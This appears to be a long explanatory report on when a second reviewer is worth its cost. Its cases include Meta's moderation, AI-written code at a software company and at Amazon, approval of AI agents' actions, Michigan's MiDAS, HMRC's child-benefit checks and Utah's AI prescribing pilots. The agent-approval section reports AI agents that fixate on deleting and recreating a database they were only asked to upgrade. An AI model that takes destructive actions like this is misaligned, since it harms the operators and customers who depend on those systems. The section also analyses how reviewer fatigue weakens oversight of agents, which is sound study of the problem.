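Meta's cross-check teams asked the Oversight Board in March 2025 how to cover more users, and as a result Meta invested more in another system, Dynamic Multi Review, according to *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025). This system varies the number of reviews with a post's popularity and potential for harm. Specialists still handle highly sensitive posts, such as those related to journalism and activism. Posts therefore get redundant review based on how serious a mistake would be, regardless of who wrote them, which answers part of the fairness objection. But Meta has not published how many reviews different posts get or how much each additional review improves accuracy.

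### More reviewers, fewer rules

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, announced several changes together. Meta would more often require several reviewers to agree before it removed a post, and language models would give a second opinion on some posts before it acted. Its automated systems would need a higher confidence level to remove content. Meta also dropped some restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender, and stopped searching automatically for less serious violations.

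The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, welcomed the plan but described it as requiring several human reviewers for any removal, which was more than Meta had promised. At the precision Meta reported for late 2025, its count of mistakes implies at least five million removals a day, and under such a requirement two people would have to review each one.

Reported mistakes then fell quickly. Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States dropped by roughly half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. By August it reported a reduction of more than 75% since the effort began, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). These figures do not show how much the additional reviewers helped, because the number of mistakes also depends on how much Meta removes:

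wrongful removals = total removals × (1 − precision).

If Meta removes half as much with the same precision, it makes half as many mistakes. Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million between those two quarters, and removals for hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The digital-rights group SMEX argues that the drop in mistakes is a by-product of this reduced enforcement. The comparison is rough because the removal figures are worldwide while the mistake figures cover only the United States, but fewer removals could explain the first 50% drop in mistakes without any improvement in review.

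A higher confidence threshold for removal could explain even the larger drop. Suppose software flags 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Of those 100 mistakes, 25 are among the 500 posts with the highest confidence scores and 75 are among the rest. If Meta stops removing the lower-scoring half, wrongful removals fall by 75% and precision rises from 90% to 95% without any human review. Meta also leaves up 425 posts that break the rules.

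Meta acknowledged in its August report that changes it made to reduce mistakes had increased violent and graphic content on Facebook, and said it had taken steps to limit this. Such posts made up 0.19–0.20% of views in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.15–0.16% in the fourth, when Meta adjusted its detection technology, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026 the figure had risen to 0.20–0.21%, an increase Meta attributes to real-world events.

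Meta describes the prevalence of most other violations as largely stable. But prevalence includes only content that the current rules forbid. A post about immigrants that broke the rules in 2024 but is allowed under the 2025 rules is no longer counted, however many people see it.

Meta's integrity reports give only totals, so they don't isolate the benefit of extra review. To measure it, Meta could randomly assign flagged posts to one reviewer or two, under the same rules and threshold, and have experts check samples of both the removed posts and those left up.

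### A second opinion or a replacement

Meta soon began using language models to screen posts out of human review as well as to give second opinions. By mid-2025 it was screening out posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rules, so that reviewers could spend their time on likelier violations, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. When a model wrongly clears a post, no reviewer sees it unless something else brings it to Meta's attention.

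In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside companies for moderation and more on AI (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). It said it would deploy the new systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods (Social Media Today). People would still handle higher-level decisions, such as account appeals and reports to the police (EMARKETER, *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*).

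The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises Financial Times reporting that language models had already taken over about half of the moderation requests people used to handle. Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to the same reporting. Meta says that in its tests the models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. One insider says the models still remove harmless posts and the rollout has too little oversight.

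A model that is slightly better than a person can prevent far more wrongful removals as a second reviewer than as a replacement. Suppose a person wrongly confirms 100 of 1,000 mistaken flags and the model confirms 87, which is 13% fewer. If the model replaces the person, 87 harmless posts come down. If both must confirm a flag before a post is removed, about nine come down when their errors are independent, and about 51 when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. But keeping both reviewers costs more and leaves more violating posts up.

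Meta's models and its reviewers probably make some of the same mistakes, because Meta trains the models on its reviewers' past decisions. If reviewers have regularly mistaken a certain kind of satire for hate speech, the models may learn to do the same. An audit that compares the models' decisions with those of similar reviewers would then count these mistakes as correct.

In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. But Meta said in March that its next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence. If the model that removes posts and the model that measures prevalence miss the same images, measured prevalence will fall more than actual prevalence. Meta could check for this by having people label a random sample of posts without seeing the AI's labels.

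The Board's co-chairs see benefits in the change, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. But in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), they warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and call for regular audits and independent oversight.

### Before removal or on appeal

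An appeal is also a second review, but it happens after the post is removed. Suppose Meta flags 1,000 posts and 900 of them break the rules. As before, a second reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless posts and wrongly clears 5% of the violating ones. If she checks every post before removal, 10 harmless posts come down and 45 violating posts stay up. If Meta removes all 1,000 at once and she only handles appeals, the result depends on who appeals. If users appeal half of the harmless posts and a quarter of the violating ones, she restores 45 harmless posts and about 11 violating ones, and the other 55 harmless posts stay down.

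| | Review before removal | Review on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Second reviews needed | 1,000 | 275 |
| Harmless posts that stay down | 10 | 55 |
| Violating posts that end up online | 45 | 11 |
| Violating posts visible while they wait | 900 | 0 |

Most people do not appeal, so relying on appeals takes much less work but leaves many mistakes uncorrected. Users may not know that they can appeal, or may decide that a holiday photograph isn't worth the trouble.

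Delay does harm whether review comes before or after removal. If a post attracts half of its remaining views each day, it has had 97% of them after five days. A five-day review before removal would let a violating post reach nearly its whole audience, and a five-day appeal would restore a harmless post when few people would still look at it. It makes sense to hide a video of abuse first and review it quickly, since a few hours online can do lasting harm. Review before removal is usually better for a news report that mentions a banned group, because news loses its value quickly and the post probably does little harm while it waits.

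Additional human review doesn't help much if the reviewers misunderstand a post in the same way. Meta removed an Indigenous artist's post opposing hatred after several reviewers in turn misjudged it, and recognised the mistake only when the Oversight Board took up the case. Yet as of mid-2022, about a third of the content in cross-check, Meta's system of extra review for some posts, could not go to the Board.

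## Approval of code written with AI

Most software companies require a programmer to get a colleague's approval before a change to the code reaches customers. AI tools now help programmers propose changes faster than their colleagues can read them. At one company that set out to double its programmers' output, nearly a third of changes ended up with no human reviewer. In March 2026, after several outages, Amazon reportedly began to require two reviewers for changes to its most important shopping systems. Software companies can also test a change automatically, release it to a few customers first, and undo it if it fails, which are safeguards that police and hospitals mostly lack.

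### From a proposed change to a release

A programmer works on a separate copy of the code and submits a pull request, a proposal that shows colleagues which lines the change adds and removes. Automated tests run the new version on inputs with known answers, for example to check that two $10 books cost $20. One or more colleagues read the change and either approve it or ask for corrections. After approval, the programmer merges it into the shared code. Many companies then release it in stages, first to perhaps 1% of customers, and expand the release only if nothing goes wrong. If a problem appears, an engineer can revert the change, which restores the earlier version.

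Requiring two approvals lets fewer defective changes through but blocks more sound ones. This trade-off is milder than in face recognition, because whoever submitted a sound change can answer the objection and resubmit it the same afternoon. Code review is rarely blind, since the second approver can usually see who approved the change and what they said about it.

### More changes than people can read

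*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They reached the target in the tenth month, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

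| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 at the end. Reviewers commented on more of them, about 65 compared with 39 before, but the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

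Much of the additional human review consisted of approvals without comments. The typical reviewer gave roughly twice as many of these as before, while her reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. A reviewer can read a sound change carefully and approve it without comment, so not all of these approvals were rubber stamps. But the changes had become longer and each reviewer had twice as many, so she probably did not read them all as closely as before.

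Careful review also got slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with a reviewer's comment took more than about 63 hours from first work on the code to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays fell, but He and colleagues found that this was because more changes skipped substantive review.

The company gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, and many of its code repositories were new, which made large gains easier. He et al. therefore treat the increase as an upper bound for the industry. They attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase per developer to AI but cannot determine how much of the rest AI caused.

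### What reversals leave out

The share of changes that reversed earlier ones declined slightly during the surge in code. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that the reduced review did no harm.

One reason is that the number of faulty releases can grow even when their share of all releases stays flat, and the harm to customers depends on the number. He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

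The count of reversals also leaves out faults that nobody notices or that engineers fix in other ways. An engineer who finds a small bug will often write a fix instead of reverting the change. A security hole may stay hidden for years, and code that works but is hard to understand may never be reverted, although every later change to it takes longer. After a few weeks, other code may depend on the faulty change, which makes it harder to remove. If fewer people read the code, they may also find fewer reasons to revert it.

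The number of reviews is also a poor measure. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) reproduces a memo that Amazon's senior engineers sent its developers in October 2026. In it, the engineers call counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures, although they say that such measures have correlated well with results so far. Rewarding staff for the number of reviews would probably lead to more silent approvals, since these are the quickest reviews to do.

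### Amazon's two-reviewer rule

Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in early March 2026. Business Insider then reported, from internal documents, that the company was starting a 90-day "code safety reset". According to NDTV's summary, the reset covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to have two people review their work, record the change in an internal approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, described these measures as temporary "controlled friction". Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* lists ordering and payments among the systems covered.

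The Financial Times had reported a different rule. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon denied this in a public statement, which *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates to 11 March. The company said it was false that it "introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools".

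The denial is compatible with the two-reviewer rule, which reportedly applied to critical systems whether or not an engineer had used AI. Amazon's statement does not mention the reset. The reported documents therefore provide reasonable support for the two-reviewer rule, while the senior sign-off rule remains in dispute.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI was to blame. Internal documents reportedly named Amazon's coding assistant, Q, as a contributor to the outage of 2 March, when shoppers saw wrong delivery times and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved the tool, an engineer followed bad advice that it had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that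 a draft document for the meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted that line before the meeting. The draft and Amazon's statement could both be accurate, because the draft covered several months and the statement covers about a week.

A second reviewer might not have prevented either of the two largest failures. In one, a reviewer who checked the engineer's work against the same outdated wiki would have found no discrepancy, though a colleague who knew how the system currently worked would have had a better chance of catching the error. The other, the outage of 5 March, was far worse, with a reported 6.3 million lost orders. Internal documents traced it to a change that an engineer had released without going through the formal approval process, a problem that requiring a second approval does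 not address.

The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems* adds that some teams had reportedly skipped or relaxed two-reviewer approval before the outages. If so, the reset partly enforced an existing rule. Enforcement is easier in software than in police work, because the release system can block any change that lacks two approvals.

Amazon says it introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after an earlier interruption at its cloud business, AWS. Under this rule, a second person must review access to the live systems that customers use. The company blamed the interruption on misconfigured access controls and said such errors can happen with any tool.

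Limiting the two-reviewer rule to critical systems makes sense because reviewers' time is scarce. If a company required two approvals for every change without hiring more reviewers, each reviewer would have half as long per change. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of defects with enough time and 35% with half that time. Two hurried reviewers would together catch about 58%, even if their errors were independent, so the second approval would bring no benefit. If each hurried reviewer caught 45% instead, the pair would catch about 70%, again assuming independent errors.

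### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents also run commands, change settings and delete files, and a company may have a person approve each action first. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who approve agents' actions over and over do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones.

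Brandwine's description is an experienced engineer's opinion, not a measurement. Hembree (2026) also points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that customers can run many more of them if nobody has to approve each step. But Brandwine's description fits the laboratory experiments, in which people became worse at catching errors after a partner or a robot had worked faultlessly for a long time.

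The share of actions that people approve would not show whether he is right. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 20 of them are harmful. A careful reviewer who stops 18 of the 20 and lets everything else through approves 98.2%. A reviewer who approves everything without looking approves 100%, which is only 1.8 percentage points higher, but lets through ten times as many harmful actions. Planted test cases, like those in the Houston fingerprint laboratory, would distinguish the two reviewers, as long as the harmful proposals could not run.

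A second approver would face the same tedium, so she would probably tire in the same way. Brandwine prefers narrow permissions, automatic limits and complete logs, with a named person accountable for whatever an agent does on her behalf. He describes agents that are asked to upgrade a database and fixate on deleting and recreating it. He says explaining to the agent why this would cause an outage worked much better than simply forbidding it. That still relies on the agent to act on the explanation, whereas denying it permission to delete the database prevents the deletion regardless of the agent's reasoning or the reviewer's fatigue.

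### When another AI reviews the code

An AI reviewer can read every change within minutes. If it goes first and reports no problems, the human reviewer may read less carefully, as radiologists did when a program showed them its result. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bots could respond within seconds, so their comments were often there before any person opened the change. The study did not measure whether this influenced the human reviewers. As with mammograms, a company could hide the AI's comments until the human reviewer has written her own.

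Late in the study, the company also began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval, without a human reader.

How much an AI reviewer adds depends on whether it finds problems that other reviewers miss. The best comparison comes from reviews of scientific papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 3.4% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a person and an AI and 20.9% for two AIs. Of the points that only an AI raised, 81.8% were correct. An AI's criticisms therefore differed from a person's almost as much as another person's did, but a second AI was more likely to repeat the first. These results may not apply to code, and the comparison doesn't count errors that reviewers missed.

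Errors should overlap most when the same model writes and reviews the code. A second run may still catch a random slip, since a model can give different answers to the same question. But if the model misread the request when writing the code, it is likely to misread the same request when reviewing the code.

Suppose 100 defects consist of 60 slips and 40 misunderstandings, and the copy catches 80% of the slips but only 10% of the misunderstandings. That leaves 48 defects, 12 slips and 36 misunderstandings. The reduction is useful, but three quarters of the remaining defects are misunderstandings, so a person who reviews the code next would do better to ask what the change was meant to do than to look for typing errors.

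To test whether its AI reviewer shares errors with the model that usually writes its code, a company can plant equally difficult defects in code from that model and from a different one. If the reviewer misses more of the defects in the usual model's code, the two share errors.

### Tests, staged release and reversal

A second approver competes for money and time with safeguards that need no other reader, and they fail in different ways.

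| Safeguard | What it stops best | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Second approver | Misunderstandings that a colleague would recognise | Errors that both readers overlook |
| Automated tests | Failures in situations that somebody thought to test | Situations nobody thought of |
| Staged release | Common faults that show up quickly | Rare faults, slow faults and security holes |
| Reversal | Further damage from a fault that somebody has noticed | Damage already done, such as lost data |

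A company can run the same tests on every change without relying on a reviewer's attention. But if one model writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same mistake. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders over $50, and the model takes this to include orders of exactly $50. It may then write a test that requires free delivery at $50, and its faulty code will pass. The test would be a more independent check if a person wrote the expected results before the code is written.

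Mathematical checking goes further than ordinary tests. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an Amazon technique that combines AI with automated reasoning, which uses formal logic to analyse how a program can behave. The technique aims to find one-in-a-million bugs that advanced AI models miss in open-source software. It should make few of the same mistakes as a tired reviewer. Somebody must still state correctly what the program is supposed to do. If the stated rule wrongly allowed free delivery at $50, the technique would not flag code that did the same.

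Some defects will get through review, and staged release limits how many people they reach. If the fault of 5 March had affected only 1% of the same customers for the same length of time, Amazon would have lost about 63,000 orders instead of 6.3 million. It is uncertain whether anyone could have confined that fault, since a change to a shared database or setting can affect everyone at once. Amazon's explanation of the incident that involved an AI tool still supports staged release, because it describes a problem of containment more than of review. The company said that its systems had allowed one team's error "to have broader impact than it should have".

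Rare faults get through a staged release easily. If a fault spoils one order in 100,000 and the first stage covers 10,000 orders, the chance of seeing even one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

A careful reader might notice such a fault in the code without waiting for an order that triggers it. She is also more useful when a failure produces no error message, as when a change lets strangers read customers' addresses.

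Restoring the old code fixes a bad change only if the old version can still run and the damage stops once it is back. It does not recover deleted records or make leaked addresses private again. A second approver is therefore more useful for changes that delete data or expose private information than for a new button colour, which anyone can undo in a minute.

A two-approval rule can also delay reversing a faulty change, since the reversal is itself a change to the code. If an engineer has to find two colleagues at three in the morning before she can restore a working checkout, the rule prolongs the outage. It is safer to let her restore the last working version alone and have a colleague review it afterwards, while still requiring two approvals for any new code she writes to fix the fault.

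## Deciding when a second reviewer is worth the cost and delay

A second reviewer prevents some wrong actions but costs money, delays the case, and sometimes blocks a correct action. A short calculation can weigh these effects, although some inputs are hard to estimate. Government agencies in Michigan and Britain removed a check to save staff time and had to correct thousands of wrong decisions. In Utah, doctors are now withdrawing in stages from checking an AI system's prescriptions.

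### A break-even rule

Suppose an organisation acts only on cases that two reviewers confirm, and the second reviewer sees only cases the first has confirmed. A share w of those confirmations is wrong, and the second reviewer catches a share d of the wrong ones. If each wrong action, such as a wrongful arrest, causes a loss L, she prevents an average loss of w·d·L per case she sees.

Each case also costs c for her time and h for the delay. She wrongly overturns a share m of the correct confirmations, and each of those mistakes costs M, perhaps because a real fraudster keeps the money. Correct confirmations make up 1 − w of her cases, so the second review pays when

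w·d·L > c + h + (1 − w)·m·M.

Let c be $25, h $5, d 0.9, m 0.05 and M $5,000. In the example of a million faces, about 54% of one reviewer's confirmations were wrong. The right-hand side is 25 + 5 + 0.46 × 0.05 × 5,000, or $145 per case. The second reviewer prevents a wrong action in 0.54 × 0.9, or 48.6%, of cases, so the review is worth its cost once L exceeds about $300. A wrongful arrest surely costs more than that, though nobody can price one exactly.

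If only 0.1% of confirmations are wrong, the right-hand side rises to about $280 and she prevents a wrong action in fewer than one case in a thousand, so L must exceed about $311,000. Most of the $280 comes from correct decisions that she overturns, and very little from her pay. Free and instant review would lower the threshold only to about $278,000, but a reviewer with a tenth as many wrong objections would lower it to about $61,000. When first decisions are nearly always right, it is therefore better for her objection to prompt a closer look than to cancel the action.

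By the same arithmetic, the value of extra reviewers falls quickly. A face match that two reviewers have confirmed is wrong only about 11% of the time, so a third reviewer is worth paying for only if L exceeds about $2,600. For a fourth, the threshold is about $24,000.

All these figures assume that the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's. If both wrongly confirm a share p of false alerts, the formula for correlated errors gives

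d = (1 − p)(1 − ρ).

With p at 0.1, a correlation of 0.5 halves d from 0.9 to 0.45, and the threshold for L doubles.

| Share of confirmations that are wrong | L must exceed, independent errors | L must exceed, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | $300 | $600 |
| 10% | $2,800 | $5,700 |
| 1% | $31,000 | $62,000 |
| 0.1% | $311,000 | $622,000 |

The last column keeps m at 0.05, but a reviewer who tends to agree with her colleague also overturns fewer correct decisions. If the correlation halves m as well, the thresholds in the top and bottom rows fall to about $360 and $344,000.

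The rule also assumes that adding a second reviewer doesn't change how careful the first one is. If social loafing makes the first reviewer less careful, w rises, and the second spends part of her time correcting mistakes that the first wouldn't have made alone.

### Why waiting times climb

The cost of delay, h, is not fixed, because it depends on how busy the reviewers are. Take one reviewer who needs six minutes per case on average, and let cases arrive at random. If she is busy for a share u of her time, and review times vary randomly too, the standard formula for the average wait before she starts on a case is

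6 minutes × u / (1 − u).

| Share of her time in use | Average wait | Time to clear ten extra cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes | 2 hours |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 5 hours |
| 90% | 54 minutes | 10 hours |
| 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes | 20 hours |
| 99% | 9 hours 54 minutes | 100 hours |

The last column helps explain why waits climb so steeply. Ten extra cases take the reviewer an hour. At 50% load she has 30 spare minutes in each hour to catch up, but at 95% she has three. She also can't use an idle quarter of an hour at nine o'clock to review cases that arrive at ten. If every review took exactly six minutes, the waits would be half as long but would climb in the same way.

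Second reviews add to this load. Suppose two reviewers each spend half their time on first reviews. If each must also check all of the other's cases, both reach full load and the queue grows without limit. If each checks only the alerts the other confirms, about 17% of them in the face example, the load rises to about 59% and the average wait rises from 6 minutes to about 8½. An organisation that budgets only for extra salaries will underestimate the delay. Meta may have made this mistake with cross-check, where decisions came to take more than five days on average.

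### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud. One aim was to cut more than 400 workers, about a third of the staff, according to Charette in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*. The old system required a person to review each accusation, but MiDAS could find someone guilty of fraud without human involvement. The number of suspected frauds rose fivefold, and the penalty was four times the disputed amount.

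The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making purely automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later rechecked the cases nobody had appealed. The agency reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it had reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer started and then referred to an investigator.

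These figures imply that about 70% of the rechecked findings were wrong. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives a higher error rate for the system, 93%. That figure comes from an earlier review that covered only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

Cases that involved an investigator were reversed about half as often as automatic ones. The gap does not measure the investigators' effect, because the agency did not refer cases at random and may have sent them stronger ones. Still, a person could have caught many of the automatic errors. In most of the reversed cases, claimants had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. Wage records can show an overpayment, but somebody usually has to ask the claimant about her intent.

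The 44% figure is more troubling because people had worked on those cases. An interim account, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers about half of the cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging makes it look as if she earned $500 every week, including the eight for which she truthfully reported no wages.

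A second investigator who followed the same practice would have repeated the error. With the earlier costs and a w of 44%, an independent second reviewer is worth her pay once a wrong finding costs about $430. For a reviewer who catches 90% of the other errors but none from averaging, d falls to about 0.25 and the threshold rises to about $1,500. Given the penalties, she might still have been worth her pay, but she would have left most of the wrong findings in place. Ending the practice would have prevented those findings without extra reviewers, and the US Department of Labor eventually disallowed it.

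Restoring human review of the automatic findings would have been cheap compared with the refunds and settlement that followed. Checking all 40,195 findings would have cost about $1 million at $25 each, or about $10 million at $250 each. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017, and the Ford School reports a $20 million settlement after claimants had waited nearly nine years.

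The agency had little financial reason to look for its mistakes while it was making them, because a wrongful finding appeared on its books as income. Charette writes that fines and newly found fraud raised its funds from around $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year. Some of the people it accused went bankrupt or lost their homes. The break-even rule gives a sensible answer only if L includes the harm to them.

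### The payroll check that HMRC moved

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, most of whom must live in the UK to qualify. In 2024 it ran a pilot in which the Home Office, the interior ministry, used flight records to find claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what happened when HMRC expanded the scheme.

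Everyone involved knew that the flight records alone were unreliable, because they could list people who had cancelled a trip or miss a return journey by ferry. So before stopping any payments in the pilot, experienced staff checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, for signs that people were still employed in the UK. This check used different evidence, which a cancelled trip would not distort. It could not help the self-employed, whom PAYE does not cover.

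The experienced staff were not available in time for the first full rollout in August 2025. HMRC used temporary workers instead and decided that the PAYE check was too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after it had already stopped the claimant's payments. Staff made this decision at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment. HMRC says that its employees, not software, decided on each suspension. But without the payroll records, those employees had little evidence of where a claimant lived beyond the travel data they were supposed to check.

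HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants by October. In a letter to Parliament, its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave the results as of 27 July 2026: about 14,400 of the claimants were eligible, 9,300 were not, and about 100 cases were still open. So roughly three in five suspensions affected families who were entitled to the money. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* refers to "over 8000" eligible claimants, but that figure seems to leave out the 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored after it brought back a simplified PAYE check.

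Those 5,327 are also the best estimate of the harm from moving the check. They make up about 38% of the wrongful suspensions that HMRC had identified by April 2026. The full check might have prevented more or fewer, since the simplified version was less thorough and tended to favour the claimant. Even with the full check, the pilot had suspended 1,411 eligible claimants out of 3,656. Other flaws contributed to the remaining wrongful suspensions, including travel data that covered five years instead of one. In Northern Ireland, where people can fly out and return by road through Ireland, 744 of the 826 claimants under enquiry were eligible. Some of the claimants HMRC cleared may not have qualified, because it had begun to accept confirmation by telephone.

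HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, while its figures imply that it closed only about 300. Some lag was normal because claimants had a month to reply, but staff also had to handle their calls, which numbered more than 22,500 by February. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October.

The PAYE check would have prevented one wrongful suspension for about every four and a half cases checked. Even if each check took half an hour, it would take a little over two hours of work to keep one family from wrongly losing income. Dropping the check did not save time in the end. HMRC opened no new enquiries for four months and restarted in March 2026 at 50 a week, with the check back in its original place. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than the £128 million it had expected for the year, partly because it opened fewer enquiries than planned.

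### Ways to ration review

An organisation that cannot afford a second review of every case can reserve it for actions that are hard to undo. Under the rule, a mistake that someone can reverse the next day has a low L. With 10% of first decisions wrong and the costs used earlier, a second review would be worth its cost if a mistake meant wrongly seizing $5,000 in wages, but not if it meant a one-day payment hold that cost the claimant $50. But the agency and the claimant may disagree about what is reversible. HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but back pay arrives too late for a family that has already missed its rent.

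Another option is to send a reviewer only the cases on which a person and a program disagree. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent. They disagree on 18% of cases and make the same mistake on 1%, so a reviewer who always settles disagreements correctly cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on only 9% of cases but make the same mistake on 5.5%. The reviewer's workload halves, but more than five times as many errors get through, so a smaller workload isn't necessarily a sign of progress. A risk score can also select cases for a second look, as in the MASAI trial, where it helped reduce radiologists' readings by 44%.

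Random samples avoid this problem because they include cases on which everyone agrees. They protect only the few people whose cases are chosen, but they are the most direct way to estimate w, which an organisation needs before it can apply the rule. The sample must be truly random, and it must include rejected cases if the organisation also wants to know what it misses. HMRC's early results show how a non-random sample can mislead. At the end of December 2025, only 8% of the cases it had closed were ineligible, but by July the share was 39%. Eligible families had good reason to send their evidence quickly, so their cases closed first.

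An organisation can also act provisionally while the review continues. HMRC did this, in a sense, when it suspended child benefit before deciding whether the claimants were eligible. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that HMRC argued in an internal document that stopping payments protected public funds and had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us". That may be true, but it left families without the money while HMRC decided, and most of them were eligible.

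HMRC now keeps paying for at least a month while it waits for a reply. For a family with one child, four weeks of benefit come to about £108 at 2026–27 rates. If 39% of claimants are ineligible, waiting costs HMRC an average of about £42 per case, even if it recovers none of the money. The other 61% avoid a wrongful suspension, so waiting is worthwhile if a suspension does more than about £70 of harm to an eligible family. The hours parents spent on letters and bank statements would probably come to that much on their own.

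### Utah's staged withdrawal

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review each decision after the fact until the 500th patient, and after that they check only a weekly sample.

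Only the first of the three stages can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, a physician can still tell a patient to stop using a cream, and the results show how often the AI makes mistakes. The weekly samples in the third stage mainly show whether the AI's performance is changing.

Small numbers can reveal common errors but not rare ones, as with staged software releases. The table assumes that errors occur independently.

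| True rate of serious errors | Chance of at least one in 100 patients | Chance of at least one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would therefore probably not appear before the weekly samples begin. If physicians then checked 20 patients a week for 40 weeks, the chance of at least one such error among all the patients they had reviewed would rise to 73%. For a 95% chance, they would need to review about 3,000 patients. These figures are optimistic because they assume that physicians recognise every error in the cases they review, although they may rely on the same photograph and answers as the AI. Some harm, such as a bad reaction to a cream, also appears only after the review.

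The schedule may still be reasonable for acne creams. If there are no errors in the first 100 patients, the rule of three used for fingerprint errors puts the true error rate probably below about 3%. Wrongly refusing a cream does little harm, so let M be $50 and keep the other costs as before. Even if 3% of prescriptions are wrong, prior approval is worth its cost only when a wrong prescription costs more than about $1,200 on average. Most mistakes with a cream probably cost much less than that. The same record would not be nearly enough for a drug that can kill.

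An earlier Utah pilot involves more risk. It lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions, and Bruce says it covers nearly 200 drugs. Physicians review the renewals for the first 250 patients beforehand and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits. That averages only about six patients per drug, so it may not provide more evidence than the acne pilot will. A fault that affects one uncommon medicine could easily go unnoticed at both stages.

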